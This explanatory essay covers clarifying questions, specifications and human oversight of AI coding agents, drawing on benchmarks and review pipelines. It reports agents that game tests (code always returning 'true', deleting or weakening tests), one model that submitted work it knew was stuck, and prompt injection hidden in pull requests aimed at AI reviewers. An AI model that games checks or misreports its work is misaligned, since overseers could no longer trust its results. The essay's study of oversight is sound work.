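Some gaps become visible only once work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, from the data company Scale AI (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), contains 300 database and code-repair tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions that an agent mostly discovers while working. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it could read only the task description. The shop's agent would likewise have more reason to ask about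 invoices after seeing that they point to the customer table. A single round of questions at the start would come too early for that, but Gulati and colleagues found that some answers lose value quickly once work is under way.

Given all the information, Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent of the database tasks and 69 percent of the repairs within three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 39 and 9 percent. The drop is steep partly because the test required an agent to resolve every gap to pass. Still, in 45 percent of one class of failures, Opus 4.6 noted in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway. Training can reduce the problem. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for questions about real gaps and penalised irrelevant or repeated ones. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks, including tasks of a kind absent from its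 training.

The newest models do better when their instructions tell them to ask first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. An agent questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 67 percent of its programs passing every test. It scored 87.5 percent on a separate quiz about what the client wanted. Across nine models, higher quiz scores went with higher building scores (a correlation of 0.89), though stronger models may just be better at both.

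### Questions a user can answer

A question is useful only if the user knows the answer. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) compared questions whose answers were in the full problem report with questions whose answers were not. The first kind tended to be about things a user can observe, such as the web address in an error message. The second kind were often about the program's internal state. The shop owner can't say whether an agent should "soft-delete the row", but can say whether the customer's address should still be on file after the deletion.

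The researchers used these findings to train a small model that only asks questions. A coding agent given the answers solved 36.8 percent of the tasks, the same share as when GPT-5 asked the questions. The small model averaged 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

### Asking with examples

A question that only repeats the word "delete" is no more use than a specification that does. TiCoder, a method that researchers introduced in 2022, asks about the result of a concrete case instead. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe its steps:

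1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests from the request.
2. The computer runs every test on every program.
3. The user sees the test that divides the programs most evenly, and says whether its expected result is right.
4. The computer discards the programs that conflict with the answer.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no useful test remains or the user has answered a set number of questions.

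The user receives the surviving programs and the approved tests, which can stay with the code to catch later mistakes.

Suppose the request "let customers delete their account" leaves open whether to erase the delivery address, the saved card and the invoices. Each can be erased or kept, so the request has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings, and the model writes one program for each. The tests create a customer with all three, delete the account, and check what is left.

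| Result shown to the owner | Owner's answer | Programs left |
|---|---|---|
| (None yet) | | 8 |
| The customer table still contains the address | Wrong | 4 |
| The shop still has the saved card | Wrong | 2 |
| The invoice still exists | Right | 1 |

The deactivation switch keeps all three, so the first answer eliminates it. If every answer halves the set, the number of answers needed is:

answers = log₂(number of readings)

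If each answer rules out half of the remaining readings, it takes three questions to narrow eight readings to one, and about ten to narrow 1,000 to one. TiCoder therefore looks for tests that split the candidate programs evenly. It scores each test by dividing the number of programs in the smaller group by the number in the larger, so a four-four split scores 1. A test that separates one program from the other seven scores 1/7, and the likelier answer would leave seven programs to choose from.

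Comparing candidate programs works only if the right one is among them. If the model writes eight versions of the deactivation switch and all of them keep the address, no test can distinguish them on that point, so the owner is never asked whether to keep it.

### How well TiCoder worked

Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method with 15 programmers, more than half of them from universities. In each of three tasks, a participant had to find the correct program among five suggestions, or say that there was none. People who saw only the list were right 40 percent of the time. Those who first judged two tests as right or wrong, which removed some of the incorrect programs, were right 84 percent of the time, reported much less mental effort and took no longer.

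A third version asked people to supply the correct result themselves, and 64 percent of their final answers were right, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the plain list. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the correct answer is 0. Everyone who was shown that answer approved it, but half of those who had to work it out answered 3. A mistake like that discards every correct program, so a user who isn't sure needs a way to skip the question. People may also approve a wrong result that looks plausible, but this small study did little to test that.

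In the benchmark tests, the researchers replaced the user with a program that always answered correctly. On 427 short Python tasks, GPT-4's first suggestion was correct 67 percent of the time without TiCoder, 82 percent after one right-or-wrong answer and 84 percent after five. Questioning could not have raised this above 87 percent, the share of tasks for which GPT-4 wrote at least one correct program in 100 attempts. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 46 percentage points after five answers when the user also corrects wrong results, but the paper's individual results average 33.5 points.

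### Deciding which questions to ask

ClarifyGPT, a 2024 system, also compared candidate programs, but turned the differences between them into natural-language questions. It asked too many because a bug in one program can also make them differ. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with the questions instead. A model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and drops any that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for one answer and three for the other, then runs all six on the same inputs. A result counts only if at least two of the three programs for an answer produce it. *CONTRA* keeps the question if the two answers lead to different results on at least one input.

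The question "Should deletion erase the address?" would pass this check, but "Should the new field be called 'active' or 'status'?" would not, because the shop would behave the same with either name.

Using its own judgement, GPT-5.5 asked about 15 percent of the missing details in *ClarifyCodeBench*, and 59 percent of its questions were useful. With CONTRA, it asked about 37 percent, and half of its questions were useful. Yet the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5 to 64.6 percent. GPT-5.5 may already have guessed many of the details correctly, or failed because of problems that no answer would have fixed. A team that adopts such a tool should therefore be more confident that it will improve the model's questioning than that it will improve the code.

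Coding tools also differ in how often they ask needless questions. Running the same small model, Claude Code asked one on 5 percent of the tasks with complete instructions, and OpenHands, an open-source agent, did so on 32.5 percent. When details were missing, each tool asked about fewer than one in ten of them.

A tool can also identify gaps in a request after the agent has built something. Fang and colleagues made a plug-in for Claude Code in which a second model examines the finished changes, without seeing the agent's report, and lists choices that the request left open. Across 40 small tasks, the plug-in found 262 decisions, 116 of which came only from this second review. For the shop, an entry might read, "The request didn't specify what happens to stored data. The program keeps the data but could erase it instead." The researchers did not test whether developers read such lists or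 act on them.

### From tests to contracts and proofs

Each TiCoder answer fixes one case. Lahiri uses the name "intent formalization" for the wider task of turning an informal request into specifications that a computer can check, and arranges them by how much they cover:

| Specification | What it states | How the computer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The right result in one case | Runs the case |
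| Code contract | Conditions that must hold before and after a function runs | Checks them each time the function runs |
| Logical contract | Similar conditions in a language built for proofs, such as Dafny | Tries to prove that they hold for every possible input |
| Domain-specific language | Everything the program should do, in a specialised notation | Generates the code from it |

A contract has a precondition, which must be true before a function runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. A contract for account deletion could look like this, with each line standing for a check that a developer or an agent would write in code:

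```
delete_account(customer)

requires   the customer has confirmed the deletion
ensures    the customer table has no record of this customer
           no stored address or card belongs to this customer
           every invoice is exactly as it was before
```

The deactivation switch violates the first two "ensures" conditions the first time anyone uses it. The last condition also settles the question the owner left for the accountant, because an unchanged invoice keeps the customer's name and address.

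A check that runs with the program reports a breach only when it happens, perhaps to a real customer, whereas a proof rules out breaches in advance for every customer and every combination of stored data. A proof covers only what the contract describes, so this one doesn't cover backups or the printing company's copy of the addresses.

Language models can write useful specifications. Lahiri reports that postconditions generated by models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection of large Java projects. Some of the most complete specifications come from 3DGen, a system that turned written standards into specifications for 20 network formats and generated provably correct code to read them. But network formats have unusually exact written standards, and most of the other evidence comes from small, self-contained functions. Lahiri lists programs with side effects and changes to existing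 code among the unsolved problems.

### What a proof cannot settle

A proof shows that code meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. Lahiri gives the example of a function that should find the elements two lists share. GPT-4 wrote a specification in Dafny with two conditions: every element of the result appears in both lists, and no element appears twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong". But a program that always returned an empty result would satisfy both conditions and so be provably correct. The specification also has to require that every shared element appears in the result.

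Conditions can be too strict as well as too loose. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a generated contract for a function that swaps capital and small letters and leaves other characters alone. The code passed verification, but the contract allowed any result for a capital letter, and its precondition excluded characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly.

A careful reader can find these faults because the requests are clear, but the shop's request is unclear. An agent could specify that a customer who has pressed the button can never sign in again, write the deactivation switch, and produce a valid proof that it meets the specification, while the customer's address remains in the database.

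### Checking the specification

A specification can fail in two ways, and each has its own test. It should accept correct results, a property called soundness, and reject wrong ones, called completeness. Lahiri proposes measuring both with known cases, before any code exists. For soundness, the computer checks that the specification accepts the right result in each case. For completeness, it replaces the right result with wrong ones and counts the rejections:

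completeness = wrong results rejected / wrong results tried

Take two customers, Ana and Ben. Ana deletes her account. The right result has her data gone, her invoice unchanged and Ben's record untouched, and the contract above accepts it. Now try four wrong results:

| Wrong result | Does the contract reject it? |
|---|---|
| Ana's address is still stored | Yes |
| Ana's card is still stored | Yes |
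| Ana's invoice is gone | Yes |
| Ben's record is gone too | No |

The contract scores 3 out of 4. A program that erased every customer whenever one left would satisfy it, because the contract has no condition about the other customers. Adding one line, "every other customer's record is exactly as it was before", rules out that program.

The wrong results should resemble mistakes a programmer or a model would make. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) produces them by altering correct programs, for example by swapping plus and minus, and uses a language model to create subtler faults when simple changes aren't enough. *SpecRL* (2026) has a model propose plausible wrong outputs directly. Either method can raise false alarms when a request allows several right answers, a problem noted in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations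 Using LLMs* (2026). If the owner doesn't mind whether Ana's record is blank or absent, changing one into the other is not a mistake, and a good specification should accept both.

Another check is to have two models formalise the same text separately and compare the results. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, did this with the numerical entry criteria of 96 clinical trials, such as limits on a patient's age. One model wrote a specification in Dafny and the other wrote a program from its own reading of the text. When GPT-4.1 mini did both tasks, the program met the specification in only 59.3 percent of usable cases. With a newer pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, the figure was 34.4 percent. The instructions for one task were to follow the literal wording and for the other to infer what the doctors meant, so this difference probably caused some of the disagreement.

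Agreement between the two readings counts as evidence only if they are independent. In an earlier version of the experiment, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, and the program met the specification at the first attempt in 50 of 52 cases. Maji points out that the models were never in a position to disagree. Even independent models can share a wrong guess, as two readers of "delete" might. Disagreement is more informative, but *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), which compares specifications written in different formal languages, concludes that disagreement can only reveal other plausible readings. The person who wrote the requirement has to choose between them.

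These checks ask for different amounts of that person's time:

| Check | What the user has to do | Misunderstanding it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Answer in a sentence | One that the agent never suspected |
| Example to judge | Say right or wrong | One that all the candidate programs share |
| Known cases | Supply or approve a few correct results | One that none of the cases touches |
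| Deliberately wrong results | Look at those the specification accepts | One that no wrong result represents |
| Two independent specifications | Decide where they differ | One that both models share |
| Reading the contract | Understand every condition | One in a condition that the user misreads |

The shop's owner could judge three examples and one surviving wrong result in a few minutes. Proving the deletion code correct would require a formal model of the database and a developer who knows a language such as Dafny, and would make sense only if the shop could not tolerate a single failed deletion. The owner would still have to approve the contract first, and is more likely to notice a mistake in "Ben's record is gone too" than in a page of logic.

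## How often to check, what to read, and what to leave to AI reviewers

The agent can still go wrong in the hour after the shop owner approves a short specification and judges a few examples. A checkpoint is a planned stop where a person checks the work before the agent builds more on it. Checkpoints take time, but skipping them lets more code accumulate on a mistake. A team has to choose how far apart to place them. It also has to choose what the person looks at, because nobody can read 3,000 lines an hour, and which checks to give to another AI system.

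### The interval between checkpoints

A simple model shows how these costs trade off. The numbers in it are invented for illustration.

- c is the time one check takes, in minutes.
- p is the number of wrong assumptions per line of code.
- k is the time a person needs to redo one line built on a wrong assumption.
- n is the number of lines the agent writes between checks.

One check for every n lines costs c/n minutes per line. A wrong assumption can enter anywhere in a batch, so on average half the batch, or n/2 lines, comes after it. Redoing those lines takes kn/2 minutes, and there are p wrong assumptions per line, so:

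cost per line = c/n + pkn/2

Longer batches reduce the cost of checking and raise the cost of rework. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives:

n = √(2c / pk)

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, a wrong assumption enters once in 2,000 lines, and each affected line takes three seconds to redo. The best interval between checks is then about 894 lines. A developer who writes 50 lines an hour takes 18 hours to produce that much, so a check every two or three working days is enough. An agent that writes 3,000 lines an hour needs a check every 18 minutes.

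| Lines between checks | Checking, minutes per 1,000 lines | Rework, minutes per 1,000 lines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 500 | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| 894 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 63 | 65 |

The total changes little near the best interval. Checking twice or half as often as is best raises it by only 25 percent, which helps because few teams could say how often their agents make wrong assumptions. The square root also reduces the effect of improvements. If a written specification prevents three-quarters of the wrong assumptions, the best interval only doubles, to about 1,790 lines.

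Checks also miss errors. If each check catches only half the errors present, half of them survive into the next batch, a quarter into the one after that, and so on. An error then lasts one batch longer on average, and is followed by 3n/2 lines instead of n/2. The best interval falls to about 516 lines, or ten minutes of the agent's work, and the total time rises from 22 to 39 minutes per 1,000 lines. A tired reviewer who misses more errors would therefore need to check more often.

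A ten-minute check is long enough to go through the agent's list of assumptions, try the feature and look at what it stored, but not to read all the code. At 400 lines an hour, 894 lines take more than two hours. Reading every line would add 150 minutes per 1,000 lines however often the team checked, so it doesn't affect the best interval between checks. But it would take nearly seven times as long as the checks and rework together, which is a strong reason to be selective about what to read.

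The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Interruptions.** If a developer needs another 15 minutes to get back into other work after each check, the real cost of a check is 25 minutes and the best interval grows to about 1,414 lines.
- **Limited attention.** Ten minutes of checking for every 18 minutes of the agent's work takes up more than half of a person's time. With two agents, it takes more time than the person has.
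- **Uneven risk of error.** Wrong assumptions probably enter more often when the agent makes a design decision than when it styles a page. A checkpoint just after the agent decides how to store deleted customers is worth more than one at line 894.
- **Unequal stakes.** The model charges three seconds for every affected line. But nobody can take back the addresses once the shop has sent them to the printing company, so the agent should stop before that step however little code it has written.

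### Adjustable autonomy

Developers' stated preferences fit a schedule based on decisions and risk better than one based on line counts. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 engineers who use coding agents, almost all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that get through review. The researchers also cite a study of 48 people in which 81 percent preferred intermediate checkpoints over a single confirmation at the end.

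The right number of check-ins varies by task and changes as a developer learns what an agent does well. Hedwig, a research coding agent, adjusts how often it checks in. It separates a developer's instructions into hard constraints and softer guidance. A rule such as "never write to files under config/prod/" becomes a hard constraint, which ordinary software enforces regardless of the language model's output. A preference for reusing existing code becomes guidance that the language model reads when relevant.

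When no hard constraint covers an action, a small statistical model estimates how much supervision it needs. The model uses 13 features, including the size of the change, how much else the change could affect, and whether the developer approved similar actions before. Hedwig then either proceeds and lists the action in a summary, proceeds and flags it for later inspection, or stops to ask. Each developer decision updates the statistical model. Three refusals on one file lead to closer supervision of that file, and five approvals on another lead to fewer questions about it. The language model can also ask on its own initiative, for example when it faces a design trade-off.

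The researchers tested Hedwig on 11 edits with simulated developers. For a cautious developer, a language model judged that four of the edits needed a check-in. Hedwig stopped six times and caught all four. Claude Code, which was given the same preferences as written instructions, stopped twice and let through two changes to the way other code calls a function. For a permissive developer, no edit needed a check-in, but Hedwig stopped four times and Claude Code never did. The test was small and involved no real developers, so it doesn't show whether people would find Hedwig's questions useful.

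Learning from approvals is also risky. The study of 400 reviewers of agents' pull requests found that approvals rose and comments fell as people gained experience, possibly because they were looking less closely. If so, an agent that treats every approval as a sign of trust would ask fewer questions as its supervisor paid less attention. Hedwig may reduce this risk by recording how carefully a developer reviews each change. But even a careful owner could approve five edits to the customer table without realising that all five relied on deactivation, which would train the agent to stop asking about that table.

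### How developers supervise agents in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers supervised agents at four points. Before a task, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then planned the work with the agent, sometimes writing some of the code themselves to show what they meant. They could also watch the agent work and review the result afterwards.

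Most of the developers never chose to look at an agent's reasoning while it worked. The researchers think this is because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Splitting the work this way creates frequent checkpoints without interrupting the agent. Watching also had limited value when something went wrong. One developer found that correcting an agent didn't get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

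Reviewing the result was harder than reviewing code they had written themselves. Developers also felt they had to read everything again after each fix, in case the agent had changed something else. To cope, they relied on four shortcuts, each of which could miss the deactivation switch:

| Shortcut | How it could fail in the shop |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | The plan describes a deactivation switch, and the code matches it |
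| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests check only that the customer can't sign in |
| Skim summaries, file names and function names | Every name looks reasonable |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | A reviewer who knows nothing about bookkeeping accepts whatever the agent does with invoices |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can follow. Reading the plan is a good way to catch a specification error if the reader knows what the owner wants, but a poor way to check what the agent built, since agents can depart from their plans. One developer also felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers, although both could misread "delete" in the same way.

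One developer took no shortcuts on serious work, reading and approving every line because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code behaved. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and mostly concerned small tasks, so they provide little evidence about how people supervise an agent that works alone for a day.

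### What to read first

Someone with ten minutes to review should start with the parts that only a person can judge and that most of the other work depends on.

| What to check | Question | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Is this what the person wanted? | Does "delete" mean erase? |
| Plan | What happens to things that already exist? | What becomes of stored addresses and old invoices? |
| Interfaces (the agreed ways in which parts of a system exchange information) | What will other code or other companies rely on? | Does the catalogue export include deleted customers? |
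| Data changes | What does the program add, keep or remove? | Why does a deletion feature add a field and remove nothing? |
| Irreversible steps | Could anyone undo this? | Has the owner approved the list before it goes to the printing company? |
| Running behaviour | What is left after the feature has run? | Is a test customer's address still in the database? |

The goal and the plan can be checked before any code exists. Data changes deserve attention because they can reveal an omission that is hard to see elsewhere in the code change. The new field in the customer table may be one line among hundreds, but a reviewer who looks there first and asks what the deletion feature deletes has a good chance of finding the error. Trying the feature can also reveal the error, as long as the person checks the database as well as the screen.

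Developers should also read more closely when a change could do more damage. Osmani suggests considering what happens if the code breaks, how long it will be in use and how many people need to understand it. In his scheme, a change to a configuration setting gets an automatic check and a glance, while a change to payments gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person responsible for that system. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, similarly told Kerner that an engineer who owns the area should see changes to payment logic, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces, whoever wrote them.

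The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, adds files in which a small edit can have large effects, including scripts that run automatically when a team builds or releases the software and instruction files that steer agents in every later session. Agents often edit files unrelated to the request, and reviewers who concentrate on the request miss those edits, so OWASP tells reviewers to open every file in an agent's pull request. That conflicts with selective reading when a change is very large, but OWASP also recommends having ordinary software flag unexpected files.

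Changes to tests need close review, because an agent can get rid of a test failure by deleting the test, weakening it or rewriting it to check for the wrong result. Some changes are necessary, since correcting the deletion feature means rewriting its old tests. The reviewer should check whether the owner wants the behavior that the new test requires.

### What AI reviewers do well

AI review is already routine at the company that Newman and colleagues studied. Of the 2,590 developers surveyed, 82 percent had used AI to review code, and most of those used it for at least half of their reviews. Among respondents, 78 percent said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4 percent said it had made them worse, while 68 percent said it had made their reviews faster and 11 percent said slower. The most common use, reported by 79 percent, was understanding a pull request. Only 23 percent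 had AI post comments that nobody had checked.

Yet respondents who had used AI review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of code than those who had not. Interviews suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt it. AI review can also create new work. At least half the time, AI comments missed important problems, according to 54 percent of respondents, and were too long or complex, according to 53 percent. Another concern was overreliance, with 46 percent worrying at least half the time that their own review was inadequate after relying on AI. The researchers found strategies that developers considered helpful for the other main problems with AI review, but none for overreliance.

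Several AI reviewers may find more faults than one. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that the tools flagged, 93.4 percent were flagged by only one tool, and none were flagged by all four. Osmani concludes that teams should combine reviewers with different strengths. The low overlap could also mean that many of the flags were unimportant or wrong, since good reviewers would probably agree about the most serious faults.

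AI reviewers can also show people where to look. According to Maddila and colleagues, existing tools comment too much on style and too little on correctness and security. Their system at Meta, Code Spotlight, picks out regions of a change that need attention and gives each a category, a severity and a reason. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes a narrower AI reviewer at the monitoring company Datadog that looks only for problems likely to cause an outage, across nearly 10,000 pull requests a week.

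All these tools are better suited to finding faults in the code than to finding missing requirements. Osmani points out that AI reviewers rarely notice a requirement that nobody wrote down. Even with a written specification, the agents in BOBA-Bench judged finished work correctly only 53 percent of the time. A team can reasonably leave style, common security faults and follow-up on earlier comments to AI. It can also have AI compare the code with the specification, but a person needs to check the result when the stakes are high.

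### What reviewers found most helpful

Newman and colleagues also asked which other changes had made review easier. The table lists eight of the 14 strategies in the survey.

| Strategy | Used it or saw it used | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
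| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| More people or hours go to review | 31% | 11% |
| The team holds training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |

These are opinions, and the researchers did not measure whether any strategy improved reviews. Respondents also seem to have chosen only from strategies they had used or seen, which puts rare ones at a disadvantage. Only 12 percent of respondents received training, but most of those who did may have ranked it among the two most helpful strategies.

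The two leading strategies move work from the reviewer to the author. An author who has to review the agent's code before submitting it will find some of its faults and should be able to answer questions about it. Authors can use AI for this step, and the researchers recommend that companies require it. But neither the author nor the AI reviewer will find the error in the shop's code if both think "delete" means "deactivate".

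An explanation of the author's intent is more useful for catching specification errors, if it comes from the person who wanted the feature. A reviewer can check the code against "The owner wants personal data erased when a customer leaves", but "This change adds account deletion" is less help because an agent could write it by summarizing its own work. One engineering manager in the study asks the team to keep with each change a planning document that explains the design and the reasons for it.

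LeadDev's survey of engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, suggests that many organisations have not settled how people and AI should divide code review. Kerner reports that 47 percent said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote, while 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged, so many organisations evidently do both. But 58 percent said they understood the intent of the code without understanding every detail, and 68 percent said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Only 14 percent had clear standards that they applied consistently.

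### A staged pipeline at Meta

Meta has written rules for deciding which changes need a person. The system that Adams and colleagues describe, called RADAR, puts most AI-generated changes through these stages:

1. RADAR checks where the change came from. Many come from runbooks, which are standard instructions for jobs such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely rejected or reversed them.
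2. Fixed rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code covered by financial-reporting law.
3. A statistical model estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident. Depending on the source and the part of the company, only the safest 20 or 50 percent of changes usually continue.
4. An AI reviewer reads the code. It accepts the change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no sign of risk.
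5. RADAR merges the change after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails any of the checks goes to a human reviewer. For human-written code, the default limit is stricter, and only the safest 5 percent qualifies. The author can then merge the change immediately and have a colleague review it later, or skip that review if the change passes further checks.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and they caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the usual rate. These results are encouraging, but RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so we should expect low rates even if its AI reviewer added nothing. RADAR's changes also spent 35 percent less time in review than changes reviewed by people, although easy changes would probably have been quicker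 anyway.

This arrangement suits work whose purpose a person has already settled. If an engineer has checked the instruction "remove code that nothing uses", nobody has to question the purpose of each of the thousand changes that follow. A mistake in the instruction would affect all of them, so Meta limits how many changes each runbook can merge per day. Nobody has checked the shop's request in this way. A risk score trained on production incidents might also rate the deactivation switch as safe, because keeping an address in a database doesn't crash anything.

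### Should people review code at all?

Some companies have gone much further. StrongDM, which sells access-security software, has an AI team whose rules state that "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, explains what the team does instead. Ordinary tests were not enough, because agents cheated, for example by writing code that always returned "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios, which are complete user stories, and often stored them outside the codebase. An AI judge looks at many runs through these scenarios and estimates:

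satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs

The team also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, which lets it run thousands of scenarios an hour without affecting the real services. According to StrongDM, people still define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter before agents start working alone.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues more generally that agents can serve every stated goal of code review faster and at lower cost, and that mandatory human review of their code neither gives meaningful assurance nor keeps up with the volume. The best evidence for this view is how poorly people review large changes. If a reviewer skims 3,000 lines and approves them, the approval may give the team false confidence. The reviewer might achieve more by spending that time writing scenarios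 with the owner. However, McCarthy gives no defect rates, so his account doesn't show that StrongDM's method catches as much as human review.

The opposing rules vary in what they require. In August 2026 Debian, a free operating system made largely by volunteers, voted on proposals for AI-assisted contributions that ranged from a ban to conditional acceptance. In the winning text of its *General Resolution* (2026), Debian neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools, but expects contributors to understand, review and test what the tools produce. It does not require review by a second person or disclosure of AI use. OWASP is stricter. It wants every AI-generated change to have a human owner and a developer's explicit approval before merging, and does not accept an AI reviewer's approval as a substitute. The British environment department, Defra, also requires a second reviewer for security-critical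 code.

The best argument for these rules is that a person can check the code independently of the models. AI reviewers may share blind spots with the agent that wrote the code. OWASP also warns that someone can hide instructions in a pull request to manipulate the AI that reviews it. A person would not follow those instructions but can be deceived in other ways.

Responsibility is another reason to keep people involved. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that at StrongDM no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that validated it or built the imitation service used in that test. If the software harms a customer, the harm is hard to trace to anyone's decision. Somebody also has to repair the software when it fails. AAIF reports that an engineer at A Place for Mom, where agents' code goes through a ten-stage AI review, uses the term "comprehension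 debt" for code that people ship quickly but may not understand well enough to fix in the middle of the night.

Requiring approval doesn't guarantee understanding, as the LeadDev survey shows, and it may not even settle who is responsible. When respondents were asked who is accountable for code that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges, 48 percent chose the person who requested the change and 14 percent chose the person who approved it. The first answer would make the shop's owner accountable for stored addresses that the owner had no reason to look for.

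The dispute is mainly about who should read the code. Both sides leave it to people to decide what the software is for, and a misunderstood request tests how well each arrangement brings that decision to bear on the result:

| Arrangement | What the code is compared with | Would it catch the deactivation switch? |
|---|---|---|
| StrongDM's scenarios | User stories kept apart from the code | Yes, if a scenario looks for the address after deletion. No, if every scenario ends when sign-in fails |
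| Debian's rule | The contributor's own understanding | Only if the contributor knows what the owner wants, or asks |
| OWASP's rule | The approving developer's understanding, with close attention to tests and unexpected edits | Possibly, but it is better at exposing a weakened test than a missing requirement |
| Meta's pipeline | Signs of risk in the change | Only if it sends the change to a person who knows, or finds out, what the owner wants |

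A scenario could protect the shop under any of these arrangements: "A customer deletes their account. A search of the database then finds their address only on old invoices." The owner can write that without reading code, and the agent should not be able to edit it. If nobody thinks of the scenario, a developer who reads the change might still notice that the deletion feature erases nothing. Reading only the changes to the customer table would take a few minutes, and the shop could leave the styling of the settings page to an AI reviewer.
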